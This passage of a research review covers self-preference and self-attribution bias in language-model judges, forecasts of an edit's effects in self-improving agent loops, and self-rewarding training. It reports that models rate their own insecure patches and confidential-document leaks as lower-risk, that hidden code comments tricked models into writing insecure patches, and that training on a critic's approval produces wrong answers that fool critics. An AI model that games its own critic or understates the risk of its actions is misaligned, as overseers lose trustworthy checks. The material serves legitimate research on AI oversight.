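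The medical result measures something broader. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so they can't yet say whether the outside judges were right. A model with a preference for thorough lists of precautions will probably write such lists and score them highly. That preference could reflect a reasonable difference of opinion about medicine, but it would still be a problem for a self-improving system, because the proposer and critic would share it and the loop would keep adding precautions.

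Something similar may explain GPT-5's results on code. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a solution, it may misread it again when grading and conclude that the code passes. That would be a repeated error rather than favouritism, and hiding the author's identity can't correct it. There is also some evidence for recognition. When Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models to guess which programs they had written, the ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. But the recognized programs may have differed in other ways.

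### Telling the judge who wrote it

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then graded their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, and nearly every judge scored those higher. The researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was only 0.003 points.

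The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Labelling a selection as the model's own instead of another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points, and it made no difference who had actually made the selection. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own but didn't lower them for work labelled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's but didn't raise them for work labelled as its own. When the models graded research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

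In the medical study, showing the real name of the model behind each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places, or about 8%. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard, because most of the bias was there without them.

### The same patch as the model's own earlier reply

A conversation can also imply authorship without stating it. *Self-Attribution Bias* compared three ways of asking a model to grade work:

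- **Fresh context:** the work appears in the user's message in a new conversation.
- **Previous turn:** the work appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

The researchers tested ten models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families and related open models on four main datasets. In the first, models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness. In the second, comments hidden in the code had tricked the models into writing insecure patches, and the models rated the risk. The third covered risky actions on a computer, such as responding to phishing emails, and the fourth covered leaks of confidential documents by email.

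SWE-bench has tests that show which patches work. When a model rated its own patches in a fresh context, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The share of pairs in which a broken patch outranked a working one therefore rose from about 1% in a fresh context to 11% in the same-turn format. Ratings of broken patches rose, while ratings of working patches changed less, so subtracting a constant from every rating would not correct the ratings.

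In one of the code settings, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 rated some leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Reversals in which a model judged its own actions more harshly were 5 to 10 times rarer.

Stating authorship outright had little effect. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed an insecure patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The shift that Chae and colleagues found, 0.43 points out of seven, is also small, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The main difference is that labels account for the whole effect in the story experiment, whereas in the coding experiment the position of the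 work in the conversation has a much larger effect.

Tsui offers a possible reason why position matters so much. In two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, he compared the internal activity when an error was in the user's message with the activity when the same error was in the model's own reply. The average difference was consistent across datasets, and adjusting the activity along it made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. The models therefore seem to represent whose turn text belongs to, and that representation affects whether they correct errors in it.

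More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget and found no consistent change. Pombal and colleagues tested fresh contexts and found that higher reasoning effort made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate at checking instructions but didn't reduce their self-preference.

### Why stored examples make a self-critic look reliable

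*Self-Attribution Bias* found that the bias largely depended on the model having actually written the work. When one model rated another's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the conversation presented the patches as the rater's own. Seven of the ten models judged essays they hadn't written more harshly when the conversation attributed the essays to them.

Developers can miss this bias when they test a critic. The natural test is to collect patches with known outcomes, insert them into the conversation and compare the critic's ratings with the outcomes. Those patches usually come from other models or from people, so they don't trigger the bias. The critic scores 0.99 in testing, then 0.89 when it grades its own work.

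The gap between an AUROC of 0.99 and one of 0.89 is larger in practice than it looks. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.99, a developer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of good patches and only 5% of bad ones. If the ratings of bad patches then rise in use until the AUROC is 0.89, while those of good patches stay the same, that threshold accepts 46% of bad patches. If 20% of proposed patches are good, the share of accepted patches that are good falls from 83% to 34%.

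A correction such as Platt scaling would fail in the same way if the developer fitted it to stored examples. The developer can avoid this by testing the critic on work it has just produced, in the format the system will use.

These numbers may not hold for other tasks. The 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for critics reading finished patches on a harder benchmark. A critic that starts near chance has little ranking ability to lose, though its probabilities could still become more inflated. The experiments also used short conversations. During a longer run, an agent may summarize or drop its earlier work, and nobody knows how that affects the bias.

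### What a fresh context repairs

Moving the work into a new conversation is an easy fix for the bias that comes from its position in the conversation. This takes a little more computation, because a follow-up question in the original conversation can reuse what the system has already computed.

How much it improves a review is less clear. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews using F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

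| Type of review | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| New conversation, work only | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| New conversation, work and original request | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically reliable. An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over a single review in the original conversation, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with records of doubtful origin. The model also reviewed in Korean in the original conversations and in English in the new ones, which complicates the comparison.

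Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the planted errors, but deliberately, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes without noticing. Tsui's results suggest that a model rarely catches its unintentional mistakes, even when they appear in a user's message.

A fresh context doesn't remove a preference that comes from the work itself. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed programs even though each came in a new prompt with no author's name, and the medical judges favoured their own answers under similar conditions. Using other models as judges helps more. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5 itself, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4. It stayed above 1 partly because models from different families pass some of the same faulty code.

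## Forecasts of a change's effect, checked against what happened

The critics in those experiments graded finished work. In a self-improving system, a critic can also forecast an edit's effect before the next test run, for example by listing the tasks the edit will fix and the tasks it might break. The run then shows which predictions were right, so a record of outcomes builds up without extra labelling.

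### Tasks an edit will fix and tasks it will break

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a loop around such lists. GPT-5.4 attempts 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, at least twice each. The same model then studies the logs and edits the harness, which starts with a single tool for running shell commands. For every edit, the model must record the failures that prompted it, their likely cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks at risk of breaking. The next round of attempts tests these predictions, and the system undoes edits whose predicted fixes don't appear.

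In one round, the model found that the agent would finish a job, confirm the result was right, and then delete it during cleanup. It added a guard against such deletions and predicted that this would fix four tasks. Three of the four recovered in the next round, including an image-rendering task that went from failing both attempts to passing both. The fourth, setting up a web server, only partly recovered, because the agent could still override the guard.

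Precision is the share of listed tasks that changed as predicted, and recall is the share of changed tasks that were on the list. Over nine rounds, the averages were:

| Forecast | Precision | By chance | Recall | By chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks the edits will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The model named 43 tasks as likely to break, and 5 of them did. Another 40 broke without warning.

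The comparison with chance probably makes the model's forecasts of fixes look better than they were. The chance figures are for random guesses among all 89 tasks, but an edit can only fix a task that is failing, and the agent failed about a quarter of its attempts. Guesses limited to failing tasks would be right roughly 20% to 25% of the time, not far below the model's 33.7%. For regressions, limiting guesses to passing tasks raises chance precision only to about 7%, because most tasks were already passing. Against these adjusted baselines, the model may not have been much better at predicting fixes than regressions. Some tasks also change between passing and failing by luck when the agent attempts them only a few times, and no forecast could predict those changes.

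For an acceptance rule, the missed regressions matter more than the comparison with chance. The figures imply that in each round about six tasks went from failing to passing and about five went from passing to failing. The model's lists averaged about nine fixes and five possible regressions. A critic that trusted these lists would predict a net gain of four or five tasks per round, but the actual gain was less than one. Subtracting the usual number of regressions from each forecast would correct the average, but it wouldn't help the critic distinguish an edit that fixes six tasks and breaks one from an edit that fixes six and breaks eight.

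The rule for undoing edits has a similar gap. It compares each edit's predictions with the results, so a regression missing from every list doesn't seem to count against any edit.

Forecasts for separate edits also can't simply be added together. When Lin and colleagues put parts of the final harness into the original harness one at a time, the new memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) by 2.2. These gains total 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks. The new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3 points, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

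The remedy for unforeseen regressions is to rerun tasks that the agent already solves. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a separate model to edit harnesses. It reruns the full batch of tasks after each edit and rewards the editor for the change in the average score. It also found that edits by strong models without this training gave unstable gains, and some lowered the score on a web-shopping benchmark.

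### Revising a draft before testing it

A forecast can also be useful while an edit is still a draft. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a forecaster to HyperAgents, a system that rewrites both its task-solving code and the code that proposes edits. Their forecaster, the Improvement Dynamics Model, is a program that gives a language model the current agent, its test results, the proposed code and the history of earlier edits. In the coding experiments, the proposer and the forecaster both initially used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the forecaster was a self-critic. The task-solving agent used o3-mini.

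For each coding task, the forecaster gives probabilities for four outcomes: the agent solves the task, submits a patch that fails, doesn't finish, or finishes without a patch. The average probability of solving a task is the edit's predicted score, *ŷ*. The system then subtracts a bias correction *b*, the average amount by which the current forecaster's past predictions were too high. It asks the proposer for one revision if

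*ŷ* − *b* < *y*,

where *y* is the actual score of the version the edit started from. For example, suppose that version solves 30% of the tasks and the forecaster predicts 40% for the draft. If its past predictions were 15 points too high on average, the corrected prediction is 25%, and the proposer gets the draft back along with the forecast for each task.

After this step, the system tests the edit regardless of the final forecast. A bad forecast can still lead the system to waste a revision or miss a chance for one.

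In one case, a draft left some instructions outside a text string, which broke the program's syntax. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The proposer repaired the string, and the revised version solved 11 tasks. An ordinary syntax check would also have caught this error, with much less computation.

### How the forecaster earns its replacement

Every five rounds, the proposer rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions. The new forecaster then has to beat the current one on the next five edits, which didn't exist when the proposer wrote it. It must have a lower Brier loss, here a version of the Brier score for several outcomes:

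loss = sum over outcomes of (stated probability − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Let *e* be the predicted score of an edit minus its actual score. The new forecaster must also not increase

average of (*e* − average *e*)².

This second test ignores constant error, because the bias correction can remove it. It measures how much the forecaster's errors vary from edit to edit, and that variation can make the forecaster rank edits in the wrong order.

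New forecasters had a lower Brier loss in 19 of 28 comparisons, including some with forecasters that the system later rejected. A fair coin would land heads at least 19 times in 28 about 4% of the time, and comparisons from the same run aren't fully independent, so this is moderate evidence that the rewrites helped.

Some of the rewrites were sensible. One forecaster began looking up how often past versions had solved each task and using those rates as a starting point. On edits collected after that rewrite, the loss fell from 0.617 to 0.595. Giving all four outcomes an equal chance would give a loss of 0.75. In another run, the proposer told the forecaster to give a concrete justification for any probability of success above 70%.

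Xie and colleagues tested how much the forecaster gained from reading an edit by withholding the code change from it for 15 edits in other domains. Seeing the change reduced the loss by 16% when the agent predicted whether conferences would accept papers, and by 20% when it designed rewards for training simulated robots. The edit therefore gave the forecaster information beyond what it had from previous results.

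### Whether the forecasts caused the gains

The original agent solved 16.27% of 166 held-out coding tasks. The best agents from runs with the forecaster gained 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary HyperAgents. These gains are medians over five runs of 40 rounds each.

The gap is less impressive given the difference in token use. Runs with the forecaster used an average of 170 million tokens, compared with 49 million for ordinary runs. Xie and colleagues also compared the best score found so far, averaged over the run. The forecaster improved this measure by 46% when both methods had the same number of rounds, but by only 10.9% when they had the same number of tokens.

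Much of the gain may also have come from revising the drafts, with or without a forecast. This table shows how well the average new agent did on ten coding tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra revision | 17.00% | 49 million |
| Revise every draft, no forecast | 29.25% | 139 million |
| Revise every draft, with forecast | 36.50% | 208 million |
| Revise only after a poor forecast | 29.50% | 170 million |
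| Same, but never update the forecaster | 28.25% | 135 million |

Most of the improvement comes from asking the proposer to reconsider every draft, with no new information. Adding forecasts to those revisions seems to help further. These comparisons are uncertain, though, because each method had only five runs. The selective method had the best median on the best-so-far measure, but the 95% interval for its advantage over each of the other revision methods included zero, whether the methods were compared at equal rounds or equal tokens.

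There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over to new tasks. Xie and colleagues took a forecaster developed on paper review and robotics and used it on mathematical grading. The resulting agents' median accuracy on 100 held-out tasks was 4 points higher than with a new forecaster. The transferred forecaster kept only its code and instructions, and the system estimated its bias correction from scratch, so the result is compatible with Afrin and Shihab's finding that borrowed corrections often make calibration worse.

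### Scoring edits without a language model's opinion

A simple statistical formula can rank edits too. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, score edits to a coding agent's prompt and control loop with

score = *w*₀ × (parent's solve rate) + *w*₁*e*₁ + … + *w*₈*e*₈ + constant.

The parent is the version that the edit changes. To get the eight *e* values, the researchers randomly compress an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text of the edit. At the start of each run, they test 96 edits on 16 tasks, four times each, and fit the weights to the results. The system then generates eight edits at a time, tests the one with the highest score and repeats this 24 times. The researchers don't use a language model to judge any of the edits.

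They measured the formula's ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On calibration edits left out of the fitting, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.34. Even so, the searches that used it had the highest average results on all four combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that the final agents solved:

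| Search method | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of the 96 calibration edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Score from parent's solve rate only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine selection | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
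| Full score | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The full score's margins were narrow. With Claude on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short programming problems, it beat the Huxley-Gödel method by 0.1 points. That method uses the test results of each version and its descendants to choose which version to edit next. With GPT-4o the difference was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). The clearest result was also with GPT-4o, where the full score beat a score based only on the parent's solve rate by 2.8 points (0.7 to 5.0). This is some evidence that the text of an edit contains useful information about its effect.

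All the search methods had the same number of test runs, but the formula used 66% to 72% of its runs to label calibration edits. This left enough for 24 search steps, compared with 144 or 176 for the Huxley-Gödel method. The formula still matched that method, which is a respectable result for a weak ranker. A system that could reuse old test records would avoid much of this labeling, as long as the proposer kept making similar edits.

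### Predicting which research idea will work

Changing a prompt or a tool is a small research experiment, and several teams have tested whether models can predict the results of larger ones. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training. The model had to predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers.

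On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for groups of five experts voting on each pair. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, reached 60.0%. The gap between the system and the expert vote is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain.

The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while GPT-4.1 without the training was right about half the time. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would therefore score 25%, so GPT-4.1's answers weren't all random guesses, but a score near 50% still makes an ordinary model a poor judge of which idea to try. Training GPT-4.1 on explanations it had written itself didn't help, and it scored about 48%.

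Accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished projects, including some that an AI had proposed. This figure is probably a better guide to a self-improving system than the 77%, because nobody has filtered such a system's proposals for publication. However, the test covered only 35 ideas.

A much smaller model can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on outcomes from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which was not trained this way.

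### Records of past experiments

Models can also use past outcomes without being trained on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would improve on a fixed starting point. Including records of earlier experiments in the prompt raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77.

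They then compared 13 models on one set of pretraining experiments. The models' rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so even the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest without. A simple method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments reached 0.78. More reasoning made little difference. Without records, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.65 at its highest, but with records it reached 0.89 at the lowest setting.

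Good ranking didn't require accurate estimates of each gain. In experiments on training a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, Claude's predictions were off by 4.2 percentage points on average, even with 34 past results available. But when it chose three of 16 candidate changes to run, the best of the three was on average only 0.8 points worse than the best of all 16. The gap was 2.2 points without the past results and 4.2 with random choices. A forecaster like this is useful for deciding which changes to run, even though it can't reliably tell a two-point gain from a two-point loss.

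Records from other projects also helped, but less, raising the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate set of pretraining experiments. They can also mislead. In one case, past experiments suggested that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve a model, but the model already used Muon and the variant made it worse. The method that averages similar experiments predicted a gain, while Claude without any records predicted the decline almost exactly.

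A self-improving system would have this problem with its own records. Wang and colleagues measured every change within a project against the same starting point, but a self-improving system moves its starting point whenever it accepts a change. An instruction to check units may help the first version of a spreadsheet agent but add nothing to a later version that already checks them. The forecaster's records therefore need to show which version each old result came from.

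### Agreeing with experts about good research

Some proposals have no outcome to check within a reasonable time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers were highly confident.

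The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the scores were consistent with guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably, but the results show no sign that skill at agent tasks carries over to judging research proposals.

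These labels are expert opinions, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone can predict which research will succeed. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues predicted results no better than chance, so a model that always agreed with such experts would also predict poorly. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might change both the labels and the model's answers.

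### Choosing what to test and skipping the test

A forecaster can be good enough to choose which edits to test but not good enough to accept them untested. Suppose a system has eight candidate edits. Their true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the forecasts follow one too, with a correlation of *r* between forecasts and true effects. The edit with the best forecast then has an expected effect of

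μ + 1.42 × *r* × τ,

because the highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With the values from the earlier example of prompt edits, μ = −1 and τ = 1, the results are:

| Correlation between forecast and effect | Expected effect of the top-ranked edit |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (random choice) | −1.0 points |
| 0.25 | −0.6 points |
| 0.77 | +0.1 points |
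| 1 (perfect forecast) | +0.4 points |

A correlation of 0.25 is near the middle of the range that Darzi and colleagues found, and 0.77 is the average that Wang and colleagues reached with past records. (Rank correlations aren't quite the same as *r*, but they are close enough here.) The weak forecaster is worth using to choose which edit to test, because its choice is 0.4 points better than a random one. Accepting that choice untested would lose an average of 0.6 points per round. In this example, accepting the top-ranked edit untested produces a gain only when *r* exceeds 0.70.

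This limit depends on how good the proposer's edits are. If the average edit were helpful, even accepting edits at random would improve the system on average, though it would still let in harmful edits that a test could have caught.

The cost of testing matters as well. As in the earlier acceptance threshold, accepting an edit untested is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the chance that it helps, *G* the gain and *L* the loss. If an accurate test costs *c* in the same units, testing first is worth *pG* − *c*, because the system then keeps only good edits. Skipping the test is therefore better only when

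(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*.

If the loss from a bad edit is five times the loss from running a test, *p* has to be above 80% for the system to accept the edit without a test. If it is 20 times as large, as it easily could be for a change to shared skills or model weights, *p* has to be above 95%. The system can also reject an edit without a test when *pG* is less than *c*.

None of these experiments checked whether edits given an 80% or 95% chance of a net improvement produced one 80% or 95% of the time. About a third of the fixes GPT-5.4 predicted came true, and it missed most of the regressions that would have lowered its estimate of the net effect. Until a forecaster's high-probability predictions have proved accurate on the current proposer's edits, skipping the test makes sense mainly for small edits that are easy to undo and whose plausible damage is too minor to justify testing.

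If the system tests only the edits that are forecast to help, it can discover which of them don't, but not which of the other edits would have helped. This is another reason to test a random sample of the rest.

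## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts

A critic that only chooses which edit to test does limited damage when it is wrong. Training the model on its own grades is riskier because the changed weights then produce both its later answers and its later grades.

The basic loop doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. A model writes several answers to a question and grades each one. The system pairs a high-graded answer with a low-graded one, then adjusts the weights to make the first more probable and the second less so, commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO). The updated model then answers a new batch of questions and grades those answers.

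### The first self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on its own grades. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Then, in each round, the model wrote four answers per question and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair.

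Two rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model also became a slightly better critic. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%.

But the average answer more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions with known answers, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. A small human comparison supported the overall improvement, but Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop could lead to reward hacking.

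*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also tried to improve the critic. The model compared two of its own gradings of the same answer, picked the better one, and was then trained to grade more like it. To keep answers from growing longer, the method chose the shortest of the top-graded answers. Four rounds of training raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without training on grading, the win rate reached 35.5%.

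But the grades drifted upwards. When two gradings gave different scores, the model preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The researchers had each version of the critic grade answers from the original model, and the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The answers came from the same model throughout, so the critic was grading more leniently. An acceptance rule with a fixed threshold would have accepted more of them each round.

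The critic's rankings held up better than its grades. The critic's agreement with GPT-4 about which of its own answers were best and worst rose slightly over the four rounds, from 61.7% to 64.5%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last. The researchers trained the grading only in the first two rounds, and report that the critic's biases limited further progress.

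*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simpler loop, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training on this reward makes likely answers even likelier, which should help when the model's most likely answer tends to be right. The analysis doesn't cover a critic that reads an answer and can be persuaded by it.

### Answers that became more convincing

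The two 2024 projects relied heavily on language models to measure progress, so some of their gains could have come from answers that appeal to such models. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) added a hidden check against the true answers.

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K questions. The models had to return a final answer and a short explanation with their reasoning mode switched off, which kept the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the critic to catch. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them from 0 to 1. Answers graded 0.5 or higher counted as accepted, and DPO trained the model to favour them over rejected ones. Neither the grading nor the training used the answer key.

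After two rounds, Zhou compared the critic's verdicts with the answer key on 1,319 test questions. The share of answers the critic accepted had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%. In five-round runs, which Zhou checked on 128 questions, the critic kept accepting about 90% of answers and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The critic shares weights with the model that writes the answers, so training might have made the critic more lenient. To control for this, Zhou had the original critic grade answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the original model and 89% of those from the trained one, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that fooled the critic after training had tidy explanations and bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average, so added length doesn't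 explain the change.

Zhou also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The gap between the critic's pass rate and accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that rewarding the critic's approval caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only about three points even with this reward, so the model had little room for real improvement in this experiment. When the critic's approval was the reward, the main way to earn more was to get wrong answers past the critic.

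The effect is also less certain with other models. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma 3 12B. In three runs the critic's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no significant change in accuracy, but in the other two the pass rate didn't rise. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which was a stricter critic of its own answers to begin with.

### How large the gap can get

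Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts, and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The critic's pass rate is

*p* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Subtracting *a* gives the amount by which the pass rate overstates accuracy:

*p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*.

Since *f* can't exceed 1 and *m* can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − *a*. In one of Zhou's runs, the trained model's critic accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of right ones. With accuracy near 20%, the formula gives a gap of about 72 points, close to the limit of 80.

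Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. The useful finding is how close the gap came to its limit in different settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
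| Qwen3 8B, school mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B, varied school mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The gap is small when accuracy is high because there are few wrong answers to accept, so a small gap doesn't show that the critic is good at catching them. In the third row, the critic still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

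This matters when the critic grades changes to the system, because *a* is then the share of proposed changes that help, which can be low even if the system solves most of its tasks. For example, if a strong agent already has a well-tuned prompt, only 20% of its edits may be improvements. For the acceptance rule, that agent is in the same position as Zhou's model with its reasoning switched off, and a critic that approved every edit would overstate the success rate by 80 percentage points.

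### Other critics and panels

Answers that had learned to please one critic also pleased others. Zhou had several models grade the wrong answers from before and after the training, without training these models themselves:

| Critic | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, the model's own critic | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
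| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Over three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

Zhou attributes the panel's failure to a blind spot that the critics share. The panel accepted more wrong answers than it would have if the critics' errors were independent, which is some evidence for this explanation. But independent critics with the same individual acceptance rates would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Most of the problem is that each critic accepts most wrong answers, and the panel does barely better than Llama alone.

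Training against the whole panel made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three critics accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%. The panel in *LLMs as a Jury* did much better, but it chose among answers from models that had not been trained to win its approval.

Choosing the answer the critic rates highest can create a similar gap without any training. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then grade them. The critic's pass rate was 20 points above the real test pass rate for a single program, and 59 points above it for the top-rated program of 16. The top-rated programs passed the real tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for the average program.

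### Making the critic answer first

Telling the critic to work out the problem itself before grading didn't help much. On a sample of 128 questions, the critic with this instruction still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Seeing the proposed answer seems to have influenced the solution it worked out.

Zhou then made the critic write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and accepted the proposal only if the two matched. The critic could see the proposed answer throughout. False acceptances fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the sample. Hiding the proposed answer until the critic had solved the problem worked about as well on the full test set, where the critic accepted 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

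If the critic's answer doesn't depend on the proposed one, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate is therefore at most its own error rate on those questions:

*f* ≤ 1 − (critic's accuracy when it solves the problems itself).

The critic solved 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem usually give different numbers. Shared mistakes would raise the rate towards the limit, which is a concern when the critic and proposer are the same model.

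Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than from committing to an answer. The model solved only about 20% of the questions when answering without reasoning, so a critic that solves 93% must be relying on extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary critic had 256 tokens for its reply, while the critic that solved the problem first had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode switched on.

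A system with a critic this good at the task could also use the critic's own answers instead of the proposer's, since the critic is right far more often. When Zhou used the hidden-answer method as the training reward, it prevented the inflation, and the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Writing its own solution first also helps a critic only if the critic can do the task. On the coding problems, this step made the 1.7-billion-parameter critic slightly worse, raising the gap for the program it rated highest from 59 points to 64. For an 8-billion-parameter critic, the gap fell from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter critic did no better.

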